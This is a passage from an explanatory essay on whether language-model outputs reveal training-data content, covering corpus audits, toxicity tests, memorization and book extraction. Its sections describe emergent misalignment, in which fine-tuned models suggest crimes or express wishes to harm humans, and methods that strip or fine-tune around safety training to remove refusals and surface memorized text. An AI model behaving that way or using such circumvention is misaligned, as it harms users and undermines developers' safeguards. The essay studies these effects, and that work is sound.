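A search can find a phrase, but someone has to read the results to judge whether they are harmful. The team searched part of an English corpus for "vaccines cause autism". Of the top five results for the exact phrase, only one clearly promoted the claim. Another was a joke page that answered the question with "No", and others covered court cases. When the team searched the German text for a rude phrase meaning "shut your face", the top results included a parody encyclopedia and a shop selling a mug with the phrase on it.

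The same kind of index can be used to search the training data for passages that a model wrote. As a first test, Altemir Marinas and colleagues searched for random passages from the Swiss German text. They found 99.5% of the 300-word passages, usually in about a tenth of a second. This text was the smallest part of their data, and the passages came from the corpus rather than from a model. The Allen Institute's OLMoTrace, released in 2025, searches for real model output. It finds the long stretches of an Olmo model's response that appear word for word in the training data and displays the documents that contain them.

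A match proves that the words are in the corpus, but not that the model learned them from that document, since hundreds of others may contain the same sentence. If the program finds no match, the model may still have learned the idea, such as the meaning of the coded insult, from pages that worded it differently.

### Corpora that outsiders cannot search

All of these methods require access to the data, but they don't cost much. Elazar and colleagues estimate that the computing for their full set of counts and checks on C4 cost $443, including $31 for the toxicity classifier. That excludes the cost of running the search index, but a university or a newspaper could afford the work.

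The main obstacle to examining training data directly is lack of access to it. *Dolma* reviewed what was public about other developers' corpora and reported that "next to nothing" was known about the pretraining data for Anthropic's Claude. Meta had disclosed more about Llama 2, including the size of the corpus, but not where the text came from.

Open corpora offer some guidance, because most developers use web data that overlaps with Common Crawl. But an outsider who knows the source still doesn't know how heavily a developer used it. Altemir Marinas and colleagues say that more than 80% of GPT-3's tokens came from Common Crawl, while Dodge and colleagues put its share of the training data at 60%. Both figures can be right because OpenAI drew on some sources more heavily than their size would suggest, which an audit that counts every page once doesn't capture.

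Searching the sources of training data also can't show what a developer removed. Researchers who searched the sources Amazon used might well have found the same abuse images and concluded that Amazon's models had learned from them, but Bloomberg reported that Amazon removed the images before training.

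## Does unfiltered output reflect the corpus?

The best case for treating a model's output as evidence of what its corpus contains comes from some very small models. BabyLM is a yearly competition in which researchers train language models on at most 100 million words, about as many as a child may have heard by age 13. The organizers supply a corpus of speech to children, children's stories, film subtitles, recorded conversations and Simple English Wikipedia.

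*BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual*, by the competition's organizers (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026), reports that models trained on this corpus can produce toxic text and hate speech. It also reports that a later analysis found racist and sexualized sentences in the corpus. The organizers then released a cleaned version for the 2026 competition.

This version of events is what supporters of unfiltered models hope for. In it, models with no safety training to hide what they had learned produced hateful text, and that text turned out to be in the training data.

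### Did the output prompt the audit?

The two studies behind this story support only parts of it. In *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development*, Salhan, Gu and colleagues (2025) tried to make a BabyLM better at conversation. A much larger "teacher" model rewrote the small model's replies, and the team trained the small model to prefer the rewritten versions. Before this training, the small model answered a question about what it liked to do in summer with several lines that could have come from a film, including "Look, I'm getting so angry."

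Their preprint describes plenty of repetition and incoherence but no toxic or hateful output. The claim that the models produced hate speech therefore rests on the organizers' summary. Salhan is one of the organizers and may have seen such output but not published it. Without examples or a rate, nobody else can tell how often the models produced it or what they were responding to.

In *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs*, Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) study social bias, such as a model's preference for sentences that fit stereotypes about gender or race. They wanted to know whether cheap BabyLM models could stand in for BERT, an older Google model that costs far more to train, in experiments on reducing bias. This required a BabyLM corpus that could teach the same biases, so they checked it for toxicity and hate speech, among other things.

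They don't cite the conversation study, and they had downloaded texts for their comparison by August 2025, two months before that study's preprint appeared. Caines and Buttery worked on both papers, so they could have heard about hateful output informally. But neither paper says the output prompted the analysis, and the organizers' word "subsequent" indicates only the order of events.

Trhlik and colleagues' analysis of the BabyLM corpus is solid. Classifiers flagged 3.12% of its sentences as toxic and 0.55% as hate speech, compared with 0.95% and 0.34% in a reconstruction of BERT's corpus. The researchers read 200 flagged sentences and judged the vast majority to be toxic, with slurs or very aggressive language. The corpus is supposedly child-friendly, but the result is less surprising given that film subtitles and adult conversations make up a good part of it. They audited the 2023 edition,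 whereas Salhan and colleagues used the corpus from the 2025 competition.

To test whether the toxic sentences affected the model, Trhlik and colleagues also changed the corpus and trained again from scratch. When they deleted all the toxic and hateful sentences, the new model showed significantly less bias and did slightly worse on tests of grammar and general knowledge. Deleting the same number of harmless sentences hurt performance about as much but reduced bias by less. When they had a larger model rewrite the toxic sentences politely, bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest the larger model may have introduced its own biases into the corpus. A polite rewrite can also remove a slur but keep the stereotype.

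This is good evidence that toxic text in a corpus affects the model trained on it, but it concerns bias, not whether the model writes abuse. The models in this experiment fill in missing words, and the tests recorded which of two sentences they scored as more likely. The researchers could also edit the corpus and retrain the model, which users of a commercial chatbot cannot do.

A BabyLM model trained from scratch on 100 million words is very unlikely to produce a slur that its corpus never contained. If it produces one, the corpus almost certainly contains it, much as a slur from ImageNet Roulette had to be in ImageNet's list of labels. The tester still can't tell whether the word appeared once in a subtitle or ten thousand times. The inference is also less informative for a model trained on billions of web pages, because hardly anyone doubts that those pages include slurs.

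### The prompt

A base model continues whatever text it gets, so a tester who enters abusive text will probably get abusive text back. Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) measured this effect in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*. They gave seven models toxic and non-toxic prompts and scored the continuations with Perspective, a Google tool that rates text for toxicity, insults, threats and similar qualities. The "Instruct" models in the table are versions that their developers trained further to follow instructions.

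| Model | Toxicity probability, toxic prompts | Toxicity probability, non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 98.75% | 20.33% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 62.79% | 2.58% |
| Mistral 7B | 99.50% | 21.67% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 79.26% | 4.67% |
| Gemma 7B | 98.41% | 20.92% |
| Bloom 7B | 95.57% | 10.33% |

Zhang and colleagues describe "toxicity probability", the measure behind these percentages, as the average toxicity score of a model's outputs. That can't be quite right, because they also give Llama an expected maximum score of only 0.84 on toxic prompts, and an average can't be higher than the maximum. In earlier work the term usually means the share of prompts that draw at least one toxic continuation in several attempts, which would fit these numbers better. If it means that here, the rate for a single attempt is lower.

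Whatever the exact measure, the base version of Llama scored almost five times as high with toxic prompts as with non-toxic ones, although its weights and corpus were the same. Someone judging the corpus from these outputs might think it full of abuse or fairly mild, depending on which prompts were used. Zhang and colleagues also examined a selection of highly toxic outputs and judged that every one depended on its prompt.

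The results for non-toxic prompts are more informative, since the tester didn't supply the abuse. But they give little evidence of hate speech. The models' scores for insults, threats and attacks on identity were all below 0.1, and only flirtation stood out. Bloom scored half as high as the other base models. It may have learned from cleaner text or differ in some other way, such as its mix of languages.

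Researchers have known for years that prompts affect how toxic a model's output is. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues released RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of prompts for comparing how readily models produce toxic text. According to *Detoxifying Language Models with a Toxic Corpus* (2022), 1,225 of the prompts count as "challenging" because every model in the original study produced toxic text in response to them. Almost any base model would appear very toxic if tested only on those prompts.

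A model's answers to challenging prompts could give a misleading picture of its training data. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021) cites an estimate that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's training data were toxic, meaning that Perspective scored them at least 0.5 out of 1. Nobody could have worked out a figure like that from GPT-2's answers to those prompts.

A tester could leave the prompt out altogether, and this may be the strongest argument for learning about a corpus from a base model. Pretraining rewards a model for assigning the right probability to each next token. If *p* is how often a token really follows a given passage in the training data and *q* is the model's estimate, the average penalty is

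−Σ *p* log *q*

which is lowest when *q* equals *p*. A perfectly trained base model that started from a blank page would therefore write hateful pages about as often as it met them in training. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* makes a weaker version of this point, that a model trained on toxic documents will by design learn some of the structure of toxic language.

In practice, the output matches the corpus less closely. Testers usually adjust how a program picks words from the model's estimates, which changes the proportions of different kinds of content in the output. Salhan and colleagues, for example, allowed only the 50 most likely tokens at each step. Repeated pages and midtraining, as with Olmo 3, also shift the proportions. Classifying the output then introduces the same errors that affect audits of the data.

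The rarer the content, the more output a tester needs to estimate how common it is in the corpus. If 0.2% of the training text were hateful, 10,000 unprompted pages would include about 20 hateful ones, enough for a crude estimate. If 0.001% were weapons instructions, a tester would need about 100,000 pages to expect a single example. Even a good estimate would give only the content's share of the corpus and would not identify any document in it.

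### Text that no document contained

Language models recombine what they learn, so their output can be harmful even when the sources were not. This makes the output much harder to use as evidence of what the training data contains than it would be if models only copied that data.

Suppose a corpus has only two sentences: "The tourists left the museum at noon" and "The thieves left the museum with a stolen painting." A very simple model looks at the last three words and picks whatever followed them in the corpus. Each ending follows "left the museum" once, so when the model continues "The tourists left the museum", half the time it will write that they left with a stolen painting, which no document in the corpus says. Modern models use far more context and rarely make such a crude mistake, but they also produce new sentences by combining patterns from different places.

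A model can easily produce hate speech in this way. If it has learned the form of an insulting joke from pages about one nationality, it can apply that form to another, even one that no page in the corpus insulted. A reader who took the joke as a sample of the data would correctly infer that the corpus contained similar jokes, but would be wrong about the target. Similarly, a model that writes an abusive paragraph about the minority in the hypothetical forum thread could have learned the tone from sports arguments and the facts about the group from an encyclopedia.

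The same problem affects images, with more serious consequences. An image generator can draw a horse in a spacesuit after learning from separate pictures of horses and astronauts. A generator that has learned from ordinary photographs of children and from legal adult pornography might combine them into an abuse image, even if its data contained no abuse images. A generated abuse image would therefore show that the model could make one, but not where it had learned to. The Stanford team had much stronger evidence about LAION-5B because it matched files that the dataset linked to against known abuse images.

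### Training after pretraining

Output can also be a misleading guide to the original corpus if the developer or someone else has trained the model further. GPT-4chan, for example, was an existing model further trained on hateful posts from a notorious message board. Further training on narrow, only mildly bad material can also make a model behave badly in general.

Betley and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned models that already worked as assistants, giving them a short round of further training on examples of code with security holes. Afterward the models wrote insecure code, as expected, but they also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming.

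OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports the same result with other subjects. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, on incorrect advice about car maintenance. When a user then asked for ten ways to make money quickly, its first suggestions were to rob a bank, start a Ponzi scheme and counterfeit money. The original model had suggested freelance work and selling valuables. Both models had the same underlying corpus, so the difference came from the fine-tuning. Someone who saw only the fine-tuned model's answers could easily attribute them to criminal advice in the corpus.

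OpenAI then looked for the cause inside the model using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into separate patterns, called features, that people can often interpret. OpenAI built the tool from GPT-4o's base model because it hypothesized that the important features had formed in pretraining. One feature became noticeably more active after fine-tuning on wrong answers than on right ones.

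To find out what this feature represented, OpenAI looked up the documents that activated it most strongly. They tended to quote morally dubious characters, so the company named it the "misaligned persona" feature. It also tested whether the feature caused the bad behavior. When researchers increased the feature's activity in the original GPT-4o, the model began to give harmful answers, though at that strength some were incoherent or broke off early. When they decreased it in the fine-tuned models, harmful answers became less common. They almost disappeared in the model trained on insecure code but not in the one trained on bad legal information.

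These tests are convincing evidence of the feature's role in behavior, but weaker evidence of its origin. A feature found in a base model presumably comes from pretraining, but OpenAI did not remove documents and retrain the model to see which ones produced it. Trhlik and colleagues could do that because they worked at a tiny scale.

The documents OpenAI published as examples are also not what most people mean by harmful training data. One is an article that quotes captured German airmen joking about attacks on British towns, and introduces the transcripts as "disturbing, often harrowing reading". The other two appear to be fan fiction, one with a scheming villain and one with a man boasting about his success with women. An audit that separates hateful pages from pages about hateful people would probably not flag the article. A model could learn a lot about villains from history books and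 novels, and fine-tuning could then make it behave like one.

Giordani (2025) offers a rival explanation in *Re-Emergent Misalignment*. He argues that fine-tuning on insecure code wears away the earlier training that made the model a well-behaved assistant, so it falls back toward its base model. On this view, the bad behavior gives outsiders a partial view of what the model learned in pretraining.

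He compared three versions of a programming model from Alibaba's Qwen family: the base model, the assistant, and the assistant after fine-tuning on insecure code. In one test, he measured the probability each version assigned to a reply in which an AI wishes it could kill humans who are dangerous to it. The probability was very low for the assistant and much higher for the base model and the fine-tuned model, which had similar results. After the words "I wish I could", the assistant's likely continuations included "help" and "provide", while those of the other two also included "control" and "erase".

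The similarity is suggestive, but part of it could arise simply because fine-tuning made the assistant less certain. A base model spreads probability over many possible continuations, so it gives an odd or shocking sentence a higher probability than an assistant does.

Giordani also compared two fine-tuning sets with identical insecure code. In one, the user explained that the code was for teaching or legitimate research. The two sets pushed the model's weights in different, often opposite, directions. This fits Betley and colleagues' finding that only the set without the explanation caused broad misbehavior. Giordani presents the result as support for his account, not proof. It seems to fit OpenAI's account equally well, since a request for insecure code with no good reason could also suggest a disreputable character.

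OpenAI's results pose a problem for the erosion account. Emergent misalignment also appeared in models without safety training, and in a related experiment with the reasoning model o3-mini, it was stronger in the helpful-only version than in the version trained to refuse. If losing safety training were the only cause, models that never had it should not have become misaligned. Giordani could answer that even a helpful-only model has learned to act as a decent assistant and can lose that too. Both accounts may be partly right, since weaker assistant training would make a model more likely to adopt other characters.

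The frequency of a model's misaligned answers is a poor measure of how much harmful text was in its pretraining data, because a little further training can eliminate those answers. After fine-tuning GPT-4o on insecure code, OpenAI trained it on just 120 examples of secure code, and the share of misaligned answers fell to 0%, even though the pretraining data hadn't changed.

### Is a stripped model a base model again?

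Companies rarely publish the base models behind their most popular chatbots, so people sometimes try to recover one from a finished model. The best-known attempt came in August 2025, days after OpenAI released gpt-oss. VentureBeat (2025) reported that Jack Morris, a doctoral student at Cornell Tech and a researcher at Meta, had altered the smaller model, gpt-oss-20b, and published the result as gpt-oss-20b-base.

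Morris said he had "basically reversed the alignment part" of the OpenAI model's training. The altered model continued ordinary text instead of reasoning through a problem step by step, and it no longer refused many requests that OpenAI's version turned down. In short tests, it also reproduced three of six book excerpts word for word. This suggests at least some text from pretraining was still in the weights after OpenAI's safety training.

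In response to criticism on X, Morris said he had recovered the base model's distribution, meaning the probabilities it gives to different continuations, "with some error", but not its original weights. This is a weaker claim than the name "base" implies. Distinguishing the distribution from the weights is reasonable because two models with different weights can produce very similar text.

The size of the error is hard to check. OpenAI released only finished models that August, so Morris had no original base model to compare with his version. He could show that his version wrote natural-looking text, but so can many models trained on quite different data. A fairer test would start with a family whose base model is public. For example, someone could alter the finished Olmo 3 model in the same way and measure how far the result differed from Olmo 3 Base. Morris told VentureBeat that he planned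 to try Qwen models next.

The altered model also kept traces of the later training. It sometimes answered like a polite chatbot when a prompt looked like a conversation between a human and an assistant. It could also do reasoning tasks, though less well, in the format OpenAI designed for the original model. As with any stripped model, the alteration itself could also have shaped the output.

Even a perfect copy of the base model might be weak evidence of what is on the web. Critics of gpt-oss argued that OpenAI had relied heavily on synthetic data, which is text written by other models. This was a guess based on the models being good at math and coding but weaker at creative writing and general knowledge. If the guess is right, an ugly passage from the base model could reflect the output of another model trained on a different corpus.

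A stripped model, then, can behave much like a base model without being one. The loss of refusals is the easiest change to check, because a user can see it at once. VentureBeat mentions that the altered model would give instructions for building a weapon, which shows that it had stopped refusing, but not that such instructions were in the corpus or even that they were correct. The book excerpts are better evidence of what the corpus contained, because a model can hardly produce a long passage from a particular book by chance.

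### How much should an output change anyone's mind?

Bayes' rule, a standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, makes this difference precise. It compares how likely an output would be if a document were in the corpus with how likely it would be if the document were not:

odds after seeing the output = odds before × (chance of the output if the document is in the corpus / chance of the output if it is not)

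Suppose a tester wants to know whether the hypothetical forum thread is in a model's corpus and initially puts the chance at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| What the tester sees | Chance if the thread is in the corpus | Chance if it is not | Belief afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar-sounding abuse | 60% | 50% | about 55% |
| A long exact match | 1% | one in a million | 99.99% |
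| No exact match | 99% | almost 100% | about 49.7% |

In the first case, the model writes abuse that sounds like the thread. The ratio is 60 to 50, or 1.2, so the odds become 1.2 to 1 and the tester's belief rises from 50% to about 55%. The real ratio would be closer to 1, because a single thread among billions of pages would hardly change how often a model wrote abuse. With a toxic prompt it would be closer still, since a base model would probably produce abuse whether or not it had read the thread.

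In the second case, the model reproduces a long passage from the thread word for word. This is unlikely even if the thread was in the corpus, because models memorize only some of their training data. But it is ten thousand times less likely if the thread was absent, so the odds that it was in the corpus become 10,000 to 1.

The strength of the evidence depends on the ratio of the output's probabilities under the two possibilities, so an output can be rare under both and still be decisive. Collecting more weak evidence is a poor substitute for a high ratio. Ten similar-sounding outputs would raise the tester's belief to about 86% if they were independent, but they all come from the same general habits of the same model. If the model learned to write that way from other pages, it will produce ten such outputs as readily as one.

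The tester's starting belief also matters, and 50% is high for a page chosen at random. Only about one in 80 of the web documents that Olmo 3's developers started with reached the final training mix. A tester who began with those odds would raise their estimate from 1.2% to 1.5% after reading similar-sounding abuse, but to about 99% after a long exact match.

The figure of one in a million assumes that the model could have produced the passage only by learning it from the thread or by coincidence. If there is a 50% chance that another page in the corpus quotes the passage, the model would reproduce it about 0.5% of the time even without the thread. The ratio then falls from 10,000 to 2, and the tester should be only about 67% sure that the thread was in the corpus. The tester can still be almost certain that the passage was in the corpus, which may be what matters to someone whose home address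 it contains.

The third case is the most common and the easiest to misread. If the tester looks for an exact match and finds none, the probability that the passage was in the corpus falls only from 50% to about 49.7%, because the model would probably have failed to reproduce it even if it had been there. Further attempts add little if the model never memorized the passage. A model's failure to recite harmful text therefore doesn't show that its corpus was clean, whether or not the model had safety training.

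## What does word-for-word recall prove?

In the calculation about the forum thread, only a long exact match came close to settling whether the thread was in the corpus. Researchers have studied such matches for years because they raise copyright and privacy concerns, so most of the tests use novels, news articles and Wikipedia, and few include hate speech or dangerous instructions. This research still gives the clearest picture of when a model's output can reveal what was in its corpus, and of how much the model can retain without revealing it.

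### Why models memorize

A model mostly learns general patterns, such as grammar and common facts, because they help it predict billions of passages. But when the same passage appears many times in the training data, pretraining repeatedly adjusts the weights toward its exact wording. Eventually the model may give nearly all the probability to a single continuation at every step of that passage.

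The chance that the model writes out a whole passage is the product of its probabilities for the individual tokens:

P = *q*₁ × *q*₂ × … × *q*ₙ

Here each *q* is the probability of the right token, given everything before it. Suppose a model simply knows English well and gives each right token a probability of 50%. It will write a particular 10-token passage about once in a thousand attempts, and a particular 50-token passage about once in a quadrillion. A model that gives each right token a probability of 99% will write the 50-token passage about 60% of the time.

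Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, in *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), found that larger models reproduce more of their training text, and that models of any size reproduce more of the passages that appear repeatedly in it. Models also reproduce more when the prompt includes a longer stretch of the text that came before the passage. A longer prompt changes only the output, because the model's weights stay the same.

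A model has memorized a text if its weights contain it, and a tester extracts the text by getting the model to reproduce it. Successful extraction is evidence of memorization. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025) quotes Carlini as saying that if someone extracts a large and unique enough piece of training data, "the only possible explanation" is that the model has stored it internally.

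A common formal definition, which *A Lightweight Method to Disrupt Memorized Sequences in LLM* (2025) sets out, starts with a training passage *x* and the text *c* that comes just before it in the corpus. The passage is extractable if the model, given *c*, produces *x* exactly when it always picks the most probable next token:

*x*ᵢ = the token *t* for which *p*(*t* | *c*, *x*₁ … *x*ᵢ₋₁) is highest, for every *i*

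To apply this definition, a tester needs the preceding text, which means having the corpus or a good guess at its contents. Someone with only the model must try other prompts and compare the output with text on the public web. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) treats tests with the true preceding text as a loose upper bound on what an attacker could recover, and attacks without it as a loose lower bound on everything the model has memorized. The public would mostly be limited to attacks without the preceding text when testing a newly released model.

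### Why the standard is 50 tokens

The usual standard for extraction is an exact or nearly exact match of at least 50 tokens (about 37 words). Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, explains that each added word multiplies the number of ways a sentence could continue, so coincidental matches quickly become rare.

Cooper, a researcher at Yale, had already tested this with Swanberg and other colleagues in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026). They used the base version of Olmo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model with 32 billion weights. They gave it the openings of 10,000 Wikipedia passages and checked whether it continued them word for word. Half of the passages came from entries that predated the end of the model's training data in December 2023, and the other half came from entries dated 2024.

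When the continuation was 10 tokens long, the model got 7.5% of the older passages right. But the estimated rate for passages it had never seen was 1.8%, so about a quarter of the apparent recall could be good guessing. At 50 tokens the rates were 0.74% and 0.04%, and the 0.04% came from a single passage whose text turned out to be in the training data.

These results also show that a model can rarely recite an ordinary page. Even with the right opening words and no safety training, Olmo 2 reproduced the next 50 tokens for fewer than one in a hundred of the older passages.

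A long match still proves nothing if the prompt supplied the text, because a chatbot can repeat a sentence on request even if it was written that morning. A less obvious problem affects a published method that searches for a short prompt that makes a model produce a chosen sentence, and treats success as proof of memorization. Cooper and colleagues used it to get Llama 2 to produce the hockey player Wayne Gretzky's famous line about missing every shot you don't take. They also got the model to produce a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made during the 2026 NBA Finals, which it couldn't have memorized because its training had ended long before.

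Their remedy is to run the same procedure on comparable text that the model cannot have seen, and to count only results that clearly exceed the results on that text. The length rule is a rough substitute for this comparison. In the Wikipedia test, a 10-token continuation could be distinguished from guesswork only if the model gave it a probability of at least about 95%, while for a 50-token continuation a probability of about nine in a million was enough.

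Some researchers doubt that extracting a passage from a model shows it was in the training data, because models can sometimes complete a real passage word for word even when that exact passage was not in the data. Cooper and colleagues answer that this research didn't rule out near-copies in the data. The difference between an exact copy and a near-copy matters little for harmful content, since a near-copy of a hateful passage is as hateful as the original.

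### Whole books from models with safety training

In a 2025 ICLR paper, Nasr and colleagues recovered thousands of training passages from models with safety training. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues tried to recover the full text of 81 copyrighted books by 47 authors from three models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek V3.1.

The team cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words and had GPT-4o write a detailed plot summary of every excerpt. They fine-tuned the models to turn such summaries into full prose, using other books as examples. Then they gave the models the summaries of a test book and collected 100 outputs for each excerpt.

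Their main measure was coverage, the percentage of a book's words that fall inside a run of five or more words that also appears in the model's outputs. A match in any one output counted, but the team first removed any run of five or more words that was also in the prompt.

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o averaged 7.36% coverage and never matched more than 26 words in a row. It wrote its own version of each scene rather than refusing, so its output gave no sign that it could recite the original. Because of the cost, the team ran the full baseline only on GPT-4o.

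After fine-tuning, coverage reached 85–90% for some books. GPT-4o reproduced 467 consecutive words of *The Hunger Games* in one output. An output filter often blocked Gemini's answer and named the book it matched. Liu and colleagues take this to mean that Google keeps copies of those books. Google must have had some text to compare the answers with, but not necessarily the text it trained the model on.

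For 51 of the books, the team fine-tuned the models only on the work of the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami, and the models still produced long passages by other writers. The extra training therefore can't be the source of those passages, which is the usual doubt about altered models. GPT-4o, for example, produced 467 words of *The Hunger Games* that aren't in Murakami's novels, so it must have learned them earlier.

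Liu and colleagues also tried fine-tuning on other data and tested recall of *The Handmaid's Tale*. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels worked about as well as training on Murakami's. Synthetic stories raised coverage only a little and brought out almost no long passages. The team's explanation is that Woolf's novels were almost certainly in the pretraining data and the synthetic stories were not, so training on Woolf reactivated other text from pretraining.

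The source of the recalled text is harder to identify. The team searched two large corpora built from Common Crawl for the 50 longest matches from each book. An exact search did not find about 90% of the matches longer than 150 words. When the search ignored capital letters and punctuation, that figure fell to about 13%. Even 13% may be too high, because it counts as missing a passage from *Divergent* that was in the corpus but broken up by a website's formatting. Pirated collections used in AI training include 80 of the 81 books, so complete copies are a likely source.

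### Cooper's critique

Cooper wrote his note in response to people considering lawsuits, who had asked him whether they could cite these results. The note concerns an earlier version of the paper. He objects mainly to the coverage figures, because any competent writer of English could produce a run of five words such as "two cups on the table".

The method also creates many opportunities for chance matches, because the outputs for a book add up to about 100 times its length and the team compared each output with the entire book. If a matching phrase occurs six times in the book, all six places count as covered. In 24 of the 243 combinations of book and model, coverage was between 20% and 51%, although no single output matched its excerpt for more than 20 words in a row.

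Cooper's other main objection is that the prompts may leak the text. A summary half as long as the excerpt, with the events in the same order, gives the model many of the book's names and phrases. He imagines a book with the words "Frodo and Sam went down to the marsh" and a summary that mentions Frodo, his companion Sam and a decision to go down to the marsh. A capable model could easily write the book's eight words from that summary. The team's method would count them as memorized, because the summary and the output share no run of five words.

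Cooper accepts the long passages as genuine. Nobody could by luck assemble 200 consecutive words of a novel from a summary. He also agrees that fine-tuning can surface memorized data, and finds it very plausible that fine-tuning could reveal huge amounts of copyrighted text in leading models. He disputes only the claim that these experiments recovered most of a book.

Cooper also points out a problem with the synthetic stories. After GPT-4o was fine-tuned on them, its coverage of *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 6.3% to 19.4%, while its longest match stayed at 18 words. The earlier version of the paper called this "near-zero extraction". Cooper replies that if 19.4% counts as a fifth of a book everywhere else, it can't count as almost nothing in a control. After the same fine-tuning, the other two models' longest matches were 64 and 90 words, so even synthetic stories seem to have brought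 out some memorized text.

The latest version of the paper has new checks, though it doesn't cite Cooper's note. In one, Liu and colleagues compared books with outputs written for unrelated books and found average coverage of 11.1%, well below the averages in the main tests. This figure is a fair estimate of coincidental matches, but it can't measure leakage because those outputs came from summaries of different books, with different names and events.

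In another check, the length of the longest match had almost no correlation with how closely the summary resembled its excerpt, which is some evidence against leakage. But the check covered only the longest match for each excerpt, and Cooper is worried about the many short ones. The control he asked for, which would repeat the procedure on books published after the models' training ended, is still missing.

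### What remains when short matches are set aside

The new version also breaks coverage down by the length of the match, which Cooper had complained was missing. The models fine-tuned on Murakami covered an average of 48.5% of the other authors' books. Multiplying that average by each length's share of the covered words gives a rough idea of how much of a book each length accounts for:

| Length of match | Share of covered words | Approximate share of a book |
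|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 76.6% | 37.2% |
| 10–19 words | 11.7% | 5.7% |
| 20–49 words | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| 50 words or more | 5.6% | 2.7% |

Only about 2.7% of an average book is in matches of 50 words or more. The usual standard is closer to 37 words, so the share that meets it is between 2.7% and 5.7%. When the team fine-tuned a model on other books by the same author, the share in matches of 50 words or more was smaller, about 0.6%. These books had lower coverage overall, perhaps because fewer of them were bestsellers.

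Many of the shorter matches probably come from passages the model remembers imperfectly, where a changed word breaks a long match into pieces. But the experiment can't separate these from matches caused by coincidence or leakage, so only the long matches are safe to count.

Recall also varied much more between books than the averages suggest. GPT-4o reproduced 68.9% of *Coraline* in matches of 50 words or more, and 43.6% each of *The Hunger Games* and *Twilight*. Gemini reproduced 41.6% of *Sapiens*. The headline claim is therefore close to true for a few very popular books, but for most of the others the models produced only scattered long passages or none.

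### The Llama comparison

Liu and colleagues also claim that alignment, their term for the training that makes a model safe and helpful, hides memorization without removing it. They tested this on Llama 3.1 405B because Meta has released both the base model and the instruction-tuned version. The base model's coverage was as high as 92%. The instruction-tuned model's coverage was between 10.5% and 24.5%, and fine-tuning it on Murakami raised that to between 49.7% and 80.3%.

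These percentages use the same disputed five-word measure. The lowest figure for the instruction-tuned model is about what chance alone would produce, based on the team's own check. Some of the later rise could also come from the model learning to write more like a novelist, which would produce more accidental matches.

The overall pattern is still hard to explain without memorization. Chance and leakage would have to explain how a base model's outputs covered 92% of a book, with a longest stretch of 2,680 words, though that stretch may combine overlapping matches from several outputs, as some of the paper's figures do. The pattern also held for two French novels even though the fine-tuning text was all in English, so a better English prose style can't be the whole explanation.

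The evidence from GPT-4o doesn't depend on the five-word measure. Before fine-tuning, the model never matched more than 26 words, and afterward it recited hundreds. At least some passages had therefore stayed in its weights throughout safety training. This supports one part of the case for releasing unfiltered models, which is that a model without safety training can recite text that the guarded version would not. It doesn't show what safety training changes inside a model.

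### When nothing comes out

Removing safety training doesn't make a model recite everything it has memorized. Cooper and colleagues showed this with the base version of Llama 3.1 70B and four books from Books3, a pirated collection that Meta had used in training. They ran each book through the model and calculated how likely it was to produce each stretch of 50 tokens, rather than waiting for it to generate the text.

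The researchers ran the same test on a newer book by each author, published after the model's training data ended. They used the highest probability in the newer book's own prose as the threshold and counted anything above it in the older book as memorized. They first had to remove the newer books' quotations from older works. For example, the newer book paired with *The Hunger Games* repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which the model had already memorized.

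By this test, the model had memorized 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*. But a tester who made 100,000 attempts at each passage could expect to obtain only 12.3% of the book word for word. The least likely memorized passages each had a probability of about 10⁻²¹ of appearing in a given attempt. At a thousand attempts per second, a tester would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to be 95% sure of seeing a particular one.

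The result for *Killer Instinct*, one of the other three books, shows even more clearly that failing to extract a text doesn't prove it was absent from the training data. The book was in the same collection, but the model gave its text almost no more probability than it gave the newer book's. A tester who tried to extract it would find nothing and could easily conclude, wrongly, that Meta had never used it.

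Word-for-word recall can prove that a passage was in the corpus, but a model may also fail to reproduce a passage it was trained on. Training may have left no detectable trace of the passage, the passage may be too improbable to appear, or safety training may suppress it. An unfiltered release eliminates only the last of these explanations, so failure to reproduce a passage still doesn't prove that it was absent from the corpus.

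### From novels to harmful content

A long match means the same thing for a hateful page as for a page of *Twilight*. The success rates would probably differ, because these tests used many bestsellers that people have quoted and copied for years. Among Liu and colleagues' test books, coverage rose with popularity, measured by the number of ratings on the book site Goodreads (a rank correlation of 0.70, where 1 is perfect agreement). A widely copied extremist manifesto might be reproduced as readily as a popular book. The hypothetical forum thread, which appeared once, would probably be more like the Wikipedia passages, most of which were never reproduced.

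The testers also knew what they were looking for. Liu and colleagues wrote their prompts from the books, and Cooper and colleagues needed the full text to calculate its probability. These methods could confirm a suspicion about a harmful document the tester already has, but they would be little use for finding documents that nobody suspected.

Private details such as a home address or phone number are much shorter than 50 tokens, so the length rule would reject them even if the model had memorized them perfectly. Because a phone number is hard to guess, a tester could instead check whether the model gives the real number a far higher probability than invented ones. Liu and colleagues also cite some direct evidence from two studies, in which fine-tuning on text containing personal information had an effect similar to the one they found with novels.

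The exact wording is the least important part of dangerous instructions. If a model explained a procedure correctly in its own words, a test of word-for-word recall would miss this, even though the model had retained the information that worries people most.

Hate speech is somewhere in between. Slurs and slogans are too short for their recall to prove much. A model might recite a long passage from a manifesto, even if it learned the passage from a court judgment that quoted it.

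## Does safety training remove harmful content or only keep it from view?

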